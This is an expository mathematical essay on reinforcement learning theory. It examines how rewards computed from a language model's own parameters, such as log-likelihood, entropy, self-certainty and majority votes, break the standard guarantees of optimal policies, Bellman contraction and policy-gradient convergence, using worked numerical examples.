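# Rewards computed from the learner's own parameters, such as model log-likelihood, and the reinforcement learning guarantees they break

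## How reinforcement learning is set up and what it can prove

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The program follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training changes the policy to increase expected reward. The theory goes back to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. For problems with finitely many situations and actions, mathematicians have proved that a best policy exists and that certain methods find it.

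Some developers of language models now take the reward from the model itself. In *Confidence Is All You Need*, Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, without an answer key. The reward was the probability the model assigned to its own answer. After 10 or 20 training steps, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 51.4% to 72.6%.

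Suppose the developers of such a model also claim that their training finds the optimal policy, because reinforcement learning provably does. The standard theorems behind this claim concern a fixed reward, one that depends only on the situation and the action. Here every update changes the probability the model gives an answer, so the same answer earns a different reward after each update. Whether that matters depends on what each theorem assumes and where its proof uses the assumption.

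### The Markov decision process

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. In the version that Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out, it has five parts:

- a finite set of states $s$, the situations in which the learner can find itself
- a finite set of actions $a$
- transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the next state, given the current state and action
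- a reward function $r(s,a)$, with values between 0 and 1
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The transition probabilities and the reward function stay the same over time. The reward function takes a state and an action as inputs, but not the policy.

A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ and a starting state $s_0$ together produce a run $s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots$ The return of the run is the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$. Averages of the return give the two value functions:

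$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,a_0=a\Big].$$

$V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the learner takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$ measures how much better $a$ is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

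The occupancy measure records where a policy spends its time, with later visits discounted:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries of $d^\pi$ add up to 1; some authors leave it out. Value is then a weighted sum, $V^\pi=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. With a fixed reward, the policy affects its value only through the weights $d^\pi$, and value is linear in them. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses this to turn the search for the best policy into a linear program, which is far easier than the original problem.

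Two more quantities compare probability distributions. The entropy $H(p)=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$ measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and $\log n$ when $n$ outcomes are equally likely; a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has entropy 0.33, against 0.69 for a fair one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

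measures how far $p$ lies from $q$. It is 0 only when the two agree, it is infinite if $p$ gives weight to something that $q$ rules out, and swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the result.

Entropy and KL divergence have both been used as self-generated rewards. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for low entropy in its next-token distributions. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses a confidence score called self-certainty, the average KL divergence from the uniform distribution over the vocabulary to the model's next-token distribution.

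### Two states, with numbers

A simple example has two states, A and B, with two actions in each, "stay" and "switch". Staying in A gives a reward of 0.2, staying in B gives 1, and switching gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

Start with a poor policy that stays in A and switches out of B. From A it collects 0.2 for ever, which is worth $0.2/(1-0.9)=2$. From B it earns nothing on the first step and then lands in A, which is worth $0.9\times2=1.8$. Now look for a better first action in each state, with the old policy taking over afterwards. In B, staying once is worth $1+0.9\times1.8=2.62$, more than 1.8. In A, switching is worth only $0.9\times1.8=1.62$, less than 2. So the policy should change in B and not in A. Repeating the procedure gives this sequence:

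| Policy | Value of A | Value of B | Better action found |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay in A, switch in B | 2 | 1.8 | stay in B (2.62) |
| stay in A, stay in B | 2 | 10 | switch in A (9) |
| switch in A, stay in B | 9 | 10 | none |

Switching out of A became worthwhile only once the policy behaved well in B. The reward for each action stayed the same, so the numbers in the table changed only because of what the policy does later.

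### A language model as a one-step problem

Prabhudesai and colleagues treat question answering as a reinforcement learning problem with a single step. The prompt $x$ is the state and the whole answer $y$ is the action. The model produces the answer, receives its reward, and the episode is over. In the formulas above this amounts to setting $\gamma=0$, so that value is just expected reward:

$$V^{\pi}(x)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

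The set of actions is enormous, but a finite vocabulary and a cap on length keep it finite, so the finite theory applies.

Text generation can also be described token by token. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The next state is the old text with the new token attached, and a reward model scores the finished sequence. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of the token log-probabilities. When the reward comes only at the end and there is no discounting, the token-level and one-step descriptions give the same expected reward. The one-step version is easier to reason with because it involves only the policy and $r(x,y)$.

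The notation for a reward can omit its dependence on the learner's parameters. When no correct answer is available, *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) writes the reward as $\mathcal{R}(x,y_{\text{pred}})$, a function of the prompt and the predicted answer. Its examples of such rewards include majority voting and entropy. The model being trained supplies both the votes and the entropy, but its parameters are not among the function's arguments.

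### A best policy exists, and iteration finds it

A finite Markov decision process has at least one deterministic policy $\pi^*$ that achieves the highest value in every state at once. Belomestny and colleagues assume discrete states and finitely many actions, and they define rewards by a deterministic function of state and action. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly states that an optimal policy based only on the current state exists as long as the transitions and reward are both Markovian (they depend only on the current state and action) and stationary (they stay the same over time).

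The one-step case shows why. For a given prompt, each possible answer has a reward, and a policy's expected reward is a weighted average of those rewards. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so a policy that always gives the highest-reward answer does at least as well as any other. This argument requires one $r$ shared by all policies, because it assumes that changing the policy changes only the weights and not the rewards. The definition of the optimal value, $V^*(s)=\sup_\pi V^\pi(s)$, also requires a shared $r$, since it ranks every policy by the same rewards.

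Finding $V^*$ is the job of the Bellman optimality operator. It takes any guess $V$ at the values and improves it by looking one step ahead:

$$(\mathcal{T}V)(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big\}.$$

The operator $\mathcal{T}$ is a contraction. For any two guesses $V_1$ and $V_2$, $\|\mathcal{T}V_1-\mathcal{T}V_2\|_\infty\le\gamma\|V_1-V_2\|_\infty$, where the norm is the largest gap over all states. The proof uses the fact that the difference between two maxima is at most the largest difference between their corresponding entries. Subtracting the entries cancels $r(s,a)$, which appears in both, and leaves $\gamma$ times an average of $V_1-V_2$. This is at most $\gamma$ times the largest gap. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that $V=\mathcal{T}V$ has exactly one solution and that repeatedly applying $\mathcal{T}$ converges to it from any start. That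 solution is $V^*$, and choosing the maximising action in each state gives an optimal policy.

In the two-state example, if the first guess for A and B is $(0,0)$, the next three are $(0.2,1)$, $(0.9,1.9)$ and $(1.71,2.71)$. The true answer is $(9,10)$, so the larger error starts at 10 and falls to 9, 8.1 and then 7.29. Each round multiplies it by 0.9, and it drops below 0.01 after 66 rounds.

All this assumes that the transition probabilities are known. Q-learning doesn't need them because it learns from sampled experience. Ding states that it converges to the optimal $Q$-function if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, rewards are bounded, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The optimal $Q$-function is still the fixed point of a single Bellman operator, defined using a single reward function $r$.

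### Greedy improvement never lowers value

The table of two-state policies is an example of policy iteration, which computes $Q^\pi$ for the current policy, switches in every state to an action with the highest $Q^\pi$, and repeats. No switch lowers the value of any state. This guarantee assumes a finite problem and exact values of $Q^\pi$, so it doesn't cover estimates with errors.

The tidiest proof goes through the performance difference lemma, which Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, use throughout their work. For an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$,

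$$V^{\pi'}(s_0)=V^{\pi}(s_0)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi'}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Here $d^{\pi'}$ is the new policy's occupancy measure starting from $s_0$. The gain from changing policy equals the old policy's advantages, averaged over the states the new policy visits. In every state, a greedy policy picks an action whose advantage is at least zero, so the right-hand side cannot be negative.

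The last change in the table can be used to check the lemma. Starting from A, the final policy spends 0.1 of its discounted time in A and 0.9 in B. Under the previous policy, switching in A had an advantage of $9-2=7$ and staying in B had an advantage of 0. By the lemma, the value should rise by $10\times0.1\times7=7$, which matches the rise from 2 to 9.

We can prove the lemma by following a run of the new policy and adding and subtracting the old value $V^\pi(s_t)$ at every step. The terms telescope, leaving a discounted sum of $r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})-V^\pi(s_t)$, whose expected value at each step is the old policy's advantage. The reward in that expression is both the reward the new policy earns and the reward used to compute the old policy's advantages, so the two must be equal for every state and action.

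### The policy gradient theorem

Language models have far too many states for tables of values. Their developers adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a policy $\pi_\theta$ in the direction that raises expected reward, and the policy gradient theorem gives that direction:

$$\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(s_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\,d^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

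Changing $\theta$ also changes which states the policy visits, but the policy gradient formula contains no derivative of the occupancy measure, so the gradient can be estimated using only samples from the current policy. In a finite problem, the main condition is that $\pi_\theta$ be differentiable in $\theta$. For continuous states and actions, Ding assumes that both sets are closed and bounded, and that the transitions, policy, reward, starting distribution and their derivatives are all continuous, so that the order of differentiation and integration can be swapped. The reward in that setting, $R(s,a,s')$, depends only on the states and action.

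For a one-step problem the theorem is a two-line calculation. By the product rule,

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta r(x,y).$$

The first sum is the policy-gradient term, which comes from changing how often the model gives each answer. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, it equals $\mathbb{E}_y[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$, the usual formula. The second sum, the reward-gradient term, is zero for a fixed reward, so the theorem follows. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training on random rewards, states the identity for language models on the condition that the reward does not depend explicitly on $\theta$.

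Suppose a model has two possible answers, with rewards 1 and 0. A softmax with one parameter per answer gives them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The gradient of expected reward is $0.6\times(1-0.6)=0.24$ for the first parameter and $0.4\times(0-0.6)=-0.24$ for the second. A small step along this gradient makes the rewarded answer more likely. The theorem guarantees a direction that increases expected reward, but it doesn't establish which policy repeated steps will reach.

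### When a stationary point is the global optimum

Value is not a concave function of the policy's parameters, so gradient ascent could in principle stall at a point where the slope is zero and much better policies lie elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under a condition on coverage, it cannot. Their result covers policies with a separate parameter for each action probability in each state. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of starting states used in training, $\rho$ the one used to judge the result, and $d^{\pi^*}_\rho$ the optimal policy's occupancy of states from $\rho$. Write $C$ for the largest ratio $d^{\pi^*}_\rho(s)/\mu(s)$ over all states, and $G$ for the largest value, over all policies $\bar\pi$, of the sum $\sum_{s,a}\big(\bar\pi(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\,g(s,a)$, where $g(s,a)$ is the derivative of $V^\pi(\mu)$ with respect to the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$. Then

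$$V^*(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)\le\frac{C\,G}{1-\gamma}.$$

$G$ is the largest first-order gain available in the direction of any other policy. $C$, the distribution mismatch coefficient, is finite when training has some chance of starting in every state that the optimal policy visits. If $G$ is zero and $C$ is finite, $\pi$ is optimal, a property called gradient domination.

Coverage is easy to lose, even in the two-state problem. The first policy in the table stays in A and switches out of B. If training always starts in A, this policy never reaches B, so its behaviour there has no effect on the gradient, and switching out of A looks worse than staying. The slope is therefore zero or negative in every allowed direction, although the policy's value is only 2 and 9 is possible. If training starts in A and B equally often, the policy spends a discounted share of 0.05 of its time in B, where staying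 has an advantage of 0.82, so the available gain is $10\times0.05\times0.82=0.41$. The mismatch coefficient is $0.9/0.5=1.8$, so the bound is $10\times1.8\times0.41=7.38$, just above the true shortfall of 7.

The proof applies the performance difference lemma to $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, then replaces the advantages with the policy gradient. Both steps assume a single reward function, so the proof does too. It also needs a fixed optimum to compare against, with $V^*$ computed from the same $r$ as $V^\pi$.

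Convergence rates follow, though some of the bounds are too loose to be of much practical use. For gradient ascent directly on action probabilities, the bound on the number of steps needed to reach an error of at most $\varepsilon$ grows with $1/((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2)$. In the two-state problem with equal starts, this bound is about 750 million steps for an error of 1, on a scale where the best value is 10. That is a worst case, and real runs on such a small problem would finish far sooner. Natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step, has a bound of $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$, or 200 steps for the same error. For ordinary gradient ascent with softmax probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues prove convergence in the limit if every state has a positive chance of being the starting state and the step size is small enough. They conjecture that this convergence can be exponentially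 slow.

These guarantees assume exact gradients and a policy class that can represent every policy. Neural networks do not meet the second assumption because they share parameters across states. With a restricted class like this, training can at most match the best policy in the class. So even with a fixed reward, the theory does not prove that training a language model finds the optimal policy.

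### The formula behind many claims of optimality

In work on language models the phrase "optimal policy" often refers to something narrower. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, weighted by a number $\beta>0$, which keeps the model close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They maximise $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the solution has a closed form:

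$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective as $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. With a fixed reward, $Z$ and $\pi^*$ do not depend on $\pi$, so the best choice is to make the divergence zero. For two answers with reference probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, rewards 1 and 0, and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives the first answer probability 0.80.

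In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to a self-generated reward. They sample a batch of answers from the current model and give each answer a reward of 1 if it agrees with the majority and 0 otherwise. They state that the formula then yields an optimal policy if the reward stays constant while the model makes infinitely many updates. In actual training, the model makes one update before the vote is repeated on a new batch of samples.

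## Identifying what a reward depends on

One can check whether a proposed reward is fixed by computing it for one state and action, changing the learner's parameters, and computing it again for the same pair. If the value changes, the reward is policy-dependent. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction between a "parametric" reward $R_\theta$ and a standard reward $R$ in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*.

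Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6. A reward based on an answer key is 1 for that answer, while a log-likelihood reward is $\log 0.6=-0.51$. If an update raises the answer's probability to 0.7, the answer-key reward is still 1, but the log-likelihood reward becomes $-0.36$.

Passing this check doesn't make a reward useful. The random rewards in *Probe with Participation Trophies* pass it, although they carry no information about whether an answer is right.

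### Applying the check to training code

Training code often uses a stop-gradient, which treats the reward as a constant while computing an update. This is easy to mistake for using a frozen copy of the model. In *Confidence Is All You Need*, Li and colleagues describe the probabilities in their reward as coming from "a frozen copy of the model". But their algorithm generates answers with the current model, takes the probabilities from that same model, and detaches them from the gradient calculation. The next batch gets its rewards from the updated parameters, so the reward still depends on the policy over the course of training.

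A KL penalty can make a fixed reward policy-dependent too. Subtracting it from the reward for each answer gives $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference probability of 0.6, a correct answer earns 1 when the policy also gives it a probability of 0.6, but 0.985 when the policy gives it 0.7. The policy gradient formula still holds in this case because the reward-gradient term averages to zero, as Korbak and colleagues show. Since a policy-dependent reward doesn't break every result, each theorem has to be checked separately.

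The check for whether a reward depends on the learner's parameters applies to the reward itself, before the algorithm compares it with other rewards. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) subtract from each answer's reward the average reward of the other answers to the same question. That average changes with the policy even when rewards come from an answer key, but subtracting it leaves the expected gradient the same.

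### Five cases

He et al. sort self-generated rewards by whether the score comes from the model's certainty about one answer or from agreement among several. The theorems depend more on which parameters the score uses and whether training changes them. These two distinctions give five cases.

A reward computed from a model is fixed if developers save a copy of the model before training and use that copy to score every answer. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* compares two runs that use the same self-certainty formula, one with the base model's parameters and the other with those of the evolving policy. Only the second run's reward depends on the current policy, so the formula alone isn't enough to tell whether a reward is fixed. Rewards based on majority votes can also be fixed. In one experiment, He and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 questions, took the majority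 once, and kept the resulting rewards for 1,024 updates.

Some rewards depend on **the policy being trained**, because its current parameters are used to compute the score. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues use the log-likelihood of the sampled answer in one version of their method, EM-RL, and negative entropy in another. RENT, the entropy method of Prabhudesai and colleagues, and RLSC, the method of Li and colleagues, also belong here. In robotics, *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) uses a policy's self-certainty as a reward at each step, where earlier work had used the log-probability of the action taken.

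Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks in which the reward comes from a separate network trained alongside the policy. In one task, the policy moves a small window over a cluttered image, and a classifier $q_\phi$ guesses which digit the image contains. The reward is $\log q_\phi(d\mid\tau)-\log p(d)$, where $d$ is the true digit, $\tau$ is the sequence of glimpses and $p(d)$ is the digit's frequency. With ten equally common digits, the reward is 1.61 when the classifier gives the true digit a probability of 0.5. If further training raises that probability to 0.9, the same glimpses produce a reward of 2.20.

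A check that changes only the policy's parameters $\theta$ would miss the reward's dependence on the classifier, which has its own parameters $\phi$. The classifier learns from the glimpses that the policy collects, so the policy still influences later rewards. The check should therefore cover every parameter that training changes. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng et al., 2019) uses a density model in a similar role. The model estimates how likely each state is, and the agent earns more reward for reaching likely states.

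**Votes among the policy's own samples.** *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes the majority vote over 64 responses to each question and trains on 32 of those responses.

A small change in the parameters may not reveal that this reward depends on them. In the two-answer example, with a very large number of votes, the first answer earns 1 whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.7, and its reward drops to 0 only when its probability falls below 0.5. With three votes, one of them cast by the answer being scored, its probability of winning rises from 0.84 to 0.91 when its own probability rises from 0.6 to 0.7. The reward also depends on luck, since the same answer from the same model can earn 1 in one batch and 0 in the next.

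*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) introduces EMPO, a softer vote. It groups answers by meaning and rewards each with its group's likelihood, which He and colleagues write as the group's share of the samples.

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, the votes also determine a reward for writing questions. A proposer writes a question, and a solver answers it several times. For arithmetic and algebra, the proposer receives a reward of 1 unless the answers all agree or all differ. The same question can therefore receive 1 early in training and 0 later, when the solver always gives the same answer. The two roles share weights in the experiments, so an update to either one changes both.

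Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, have a model write out its reasoning $z$ and reward it with the log-likelihood of a reference answer $a^\star$ from the dataset, $\log\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid x,z)$. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the same kind of reward. It keeps the reasoning, replaces the model's final answer with the correct one, and runs the result through the current policy to get the log-likelihood.

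The correct answer is supplied from outside, but the reward is the log-probability that the policy assigns to it. If an update raises the probability of that answer after a given piece of reasoning from 0.3 to 0.5, the reward for the same reasoning rises from $-1.20$ to $-0.69$.

Without the logarithm, the same objective can have a policy-dependent reward or a fixed one, depending on what counts as the action. VeriFree, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues also test, uses the probability $\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid x,z)$ itself as the reward. If the action is the reasoning alone, this reward is policy-dependent. It equals the expected value of a simpler reward, which is 1 if an answer $a$ sampled after the reasoning matches $a^\star$ and 0 otherwise. If the action includes both the reasoning and the sampled answer, this simpler reward is fixed, and the expected reward is unchanged. The log-likelihood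 reward can't be rewritten this way, because the expected value of a fixed reward is linear in the answer probabilities and a logarithm is not.

Some rewards depend on both the policy's likelihoods and the other samples drawn for the same prompt. For example, JEPO, another method in the comparison by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, samples several pieces of reasoning for a prompt, averages the probability of the reference answer over them, and takes the logarithm of the average.

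### The formulas

In this table, $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer $y$, $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, $\text{ans}(y)$ is the final answer in $y$, and $\psi$ stands for the parameters of a density model.

| Reward | Formula | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-likelihood | $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ | EM-RL (sequence version) |
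| Length-normalised log-likelihood | $\frac{1}{T}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ | EM-RL, as He and colleagues write it |
| Sequence probability | $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ | RLSC |
| Negative token entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}H(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}))$ | RENT; EM-RL (token version), without the $\frac{1}{T}$ |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}))$ | Intuitor, from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* |
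| Majority vote | 1 if $\text{ans}(y)$ is the most frequent answer among $N$ samples from $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$, otherwise 0 | TTRL |
| Reference-answer log-likelihood | $\log\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid x,z)$ | GeneralThinker |
| Log-density of a state | $\log p_{\psi_{t-1}}(s_t)$ | SMiRL |

Dividing log-likelihood by length can reverse a ranking. An answer of 10 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a log-likelihood of $-1.05$, so it gets a higher reward than an answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.95, which has a log-likelihood of $-5.13$. Averaging over tokens gives $-0.105$ for the short answer and $-0.051$ for the long one, which now ranks higher. Anyone making a claim about "the log-likelihood reward" should therefore specify whether it is the sum or the average over tokens.

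Negative entropy and self-certainty can also disagree, although He and colleagues describe them as functionally similar. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens. One distribution gives a single token probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, and a second gives two tokens 0.4995 each and the other two 0.0005 each. The first distribution gets the higher reward under negative entropy ($-0.17$ versus $-0.70$), but the second gets the higher reward under self-certainty (2.76 versus 2.08). This happens because self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally and grows quickly when some of them become very unlikely.

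A reward can also depend on the policy in principle but hardly at all in practice. Li and colleagues suggest adding a small constant, such as 0.1, to the sequence probability. An answer of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a probability of about 0.0000002, so its reward is about 0.1000002, almost all of which is the constant.

### Policy dependence, drift and history

A reward can fail to be fixed in three separate ways:

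- It is policy-dependent if changing $\theta$ changes the reward for the same state and action, with everything else held the same.
- It drifts if that reward changes as training goes on, even when $\theta$ is held the same.
- It is history-dependent if it varies with earlier events in the same episode that the state does not record.

The log-likelihood reward for a whole answer is policy-dependent. It does not depend on earlier history, because an episode has only one step, and it does not drift, because it is always the same function of $\theta$. If the answer's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.7, its reward rises from $-0.51$ to $-0.36$, and restoring the old parameters brings it back to $-0.51$.

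This gives a practical test for drift, which is to restore an early version of the policy late in training, leave everything else unchanged, and score an old answer again. If the reward doesn't return to its old value, something other than the policy has changed. For majority voting, the test needs many samples to average out sampling noise. The majority-vote reward is policy-dependent and does not drift, although He et al. write it as $r_k$, where $k$ counts the training rounds, which could suggest drift. Restoring the policy from round $k$ also restores the distribution of its votes.

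A reward can drift without depending on the policy. Suppose developers score answers against an answer key and phase in a penalty for long answers. A correct answer of 500 tokens earns 1 at the start and 0.8 after 1,000 updates, whatever the policy. A reward computed from a frozen copy of the policy also drifts if developers replace the copy every 100 updates. Between replacements, changing $\theta$ has no effect on the reward. Each replacement uses a newer version of the policy, so the policy does influence the reward, but with a delay.

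In the basic version of SMiRL, the reward depends on the episode's history but not on the policy's parameters. The density model starts afresh in each episode and learns only from the states the agent has visited so far. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the model estimates a state's probability as its visits plus one, divided by total visits plus two. After three visits to A, reaching A again earns $\log 0.8=-0.22$. After three visits to B, reaching A earns $\log 0.2=-1.61$. The same history would earn the same reward at any point in training.

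Berseth and colleagues remove this dependence by augmenting the state the policy observes with the density model's parameters and the number of steps so far. In the example, "at A after three visits to A" and "at A after three visits to B" become different states, each with its own fixed reward. The standard theory then applies to the larger problem.

Adding the density model's parameters to the state is not enough when the reward also depends on a model that learns across episodes. For images, Berseth and colleagues first compress each frame with a neural network, then fit the density model to the compressed frames. They keep training this network across episodes, which they acknowledge makes the objective "somewhat non-stationary". The augmented state contains the density model's parameters but not the network's, so identical episodes early and late in training can earn different rewards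 in what the policy observes as the same state.

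## Checking each theorem when the reward follows the policy

A proof that uses one reward function for two different policies breaks down when each policy has its own. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give an example small enough to check by hand. They study "performative" problems, in which the environment reacts to the policy, as when people change their habits in response to a recommender system. The example has one state and two actions, $a$ and $b$. A policy that takes $a$ with probability $\theta$ faces the rewards

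$$r(a)=\tfrac12-\varepsilon\theta,\qquad r(b)=\tfrac12+\varepsilon\theta.$$

The parameter $\varepsilon$, which is 0.2 throughout, sets how strongly the rewards depend on the policy. The expected reward is $\theta\,r(a)+(1-\theta)\,r(b)=0.5+0.2\theta-0.4\theta^2$, which is highest at $\theta=1/4$.

| $\theta$ | Reward for $a$ | Reward for $b$ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always $b$) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
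| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.476 |
| 1 (always $a$) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.300 |

In this example the environment changes the reward, whereas a self-generated reward changes because the model's parameters change. The proofs are the same in both cases because they use only the fact that $r$ differs between policies. The problem has a single step unless a discount factor is mentioned.

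### The best policy may have to randomise

For a fixed reward, the existence proof moves all of a policy's probability to the action with the highest reward. At $\theta=1/4$ that action is $b$, with a reward of 0.55. But a policy that always takes $b$ has $\theta=0$, where the reward for $b$ is only 0.5. The proof assumes that moving the probability leaves the rewards unchanged. Here the rewards change, and neither deterministic policy reaches 0.525.

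The linear program for multi-step problems also assumes a fixed reward. Value is then linear in the occupancy measure, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible measures, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies. If the reward vector changes with the occupancy measure, value is no longer linear, and its maximum can lie in the interior, as it does at $\theta=1/4$.

Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, consider objectives that are concave functions of the occupancy measure. One of their examples is the entropy of the states a learner visits. Using this objective is the same as rewarding the learner with $-\log$ of the share of time it spends in each state, so the reward depends on the policy. They point out that the Bellman equation fails for such objectives, and so do dynamic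 programming and Q-learning, which rely on it.

The standard theorem also guarantees a single policy that is best from every starting state, and this can fail too. Suppose a model answers yes or no to two questions. On the first, either answer earns the probability that the model says yes to the second. On the second, "no" earns 1 and "yes" earns 0. The best policy for the first question is to always say yes to the second, while the best policy for the second is to always say no. The optimal policy then depends on the distribution of starting states, as Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) note in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*.

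There may not even be a best policy. Bell and colleagues show that one exists if rewards and transitions are bounded and change continuously with the policy, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a maximum. Suppose instead that a model with two possible answers gets a reward of 1 for an answer that fewer than half of its samples agree with, and that the number of samples is unlimited. If the model gives the first answer with probability 0.49, its expected reward is 0.49, and if it does so with probability 0.499, its expected reward is 0.499. At exactly 0.5 neither answer is in the minority, so the reward drops to 0. The expected reward can get arbitrarily close to 0.5 but never reaches it.

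A theorem's conclusion can still hold when its proof fails. For example, under a majority-vote reward, a model that always gives the same answer always earns 1, the highest possible reward. So a deterministic optimal policy exists, whether or not the answer is correct.

### The Bellman operator has no single reward to act on

When the reward depends on the policy, we must choose a policy to compute $r(s,a)$ before we can apply the Bellman optimality operator $\mathcal{T}$, but the operator is supposed to find the policy.

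If the reward is held at its value for the current policy, $\mathcal{T}$ is a contraction again, but its fixed point is the optimal value for that held reward, not for the reward that changes with the policy. Suppose the two-action choice repeats forever with $\gamma=0.9$, which multiplies every value by 10. At $\theta=1/4$ the fixed point is 5.5, the value of earning 0.55 at every step, but the best value any policy can achieve is 5.25.

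Another option is to update the reward between rounds. The contraction proof subtracts one application of $\mathcal{T}$ from another, and $r(s,a)$ cancels because both contain it. If the two applications use different rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, their difference remains:

$$\|\mathcal{T}_1V_1-\mathcal{T}_2V_2\|_\infty\le\|r_1-r_2\|_\infty+\gamma\|V_1-V_2\|_\infty.$$

Two identical guesses can now turn into different ones, so Banach's theorem no longer guarantees convergence.

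One could instead maximise over probability distributions on the actions, evaluating each one with the rewards it produces. This gives the right answer, 5.25, in the example, and it works when the reward in a state depends only on the policy's action probabilities in that state. But the maximum is now over infinitely many distributions instead of a finite list of actions, and for a one-step problem this is the same as the original problem.

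The Bellman optimality equation also no longer identifies the best policy. It requires a policy's value to equal the highest value available from any first action. The best policy, at $\theta=1/4$, violates the equation because its value is 0.525 while the reward for $b$ is 0.55. The policy that always takes $b$ satisfies the equation because both actions then have a reward of 0.5, even though its value is 0.025 below the best policy's.

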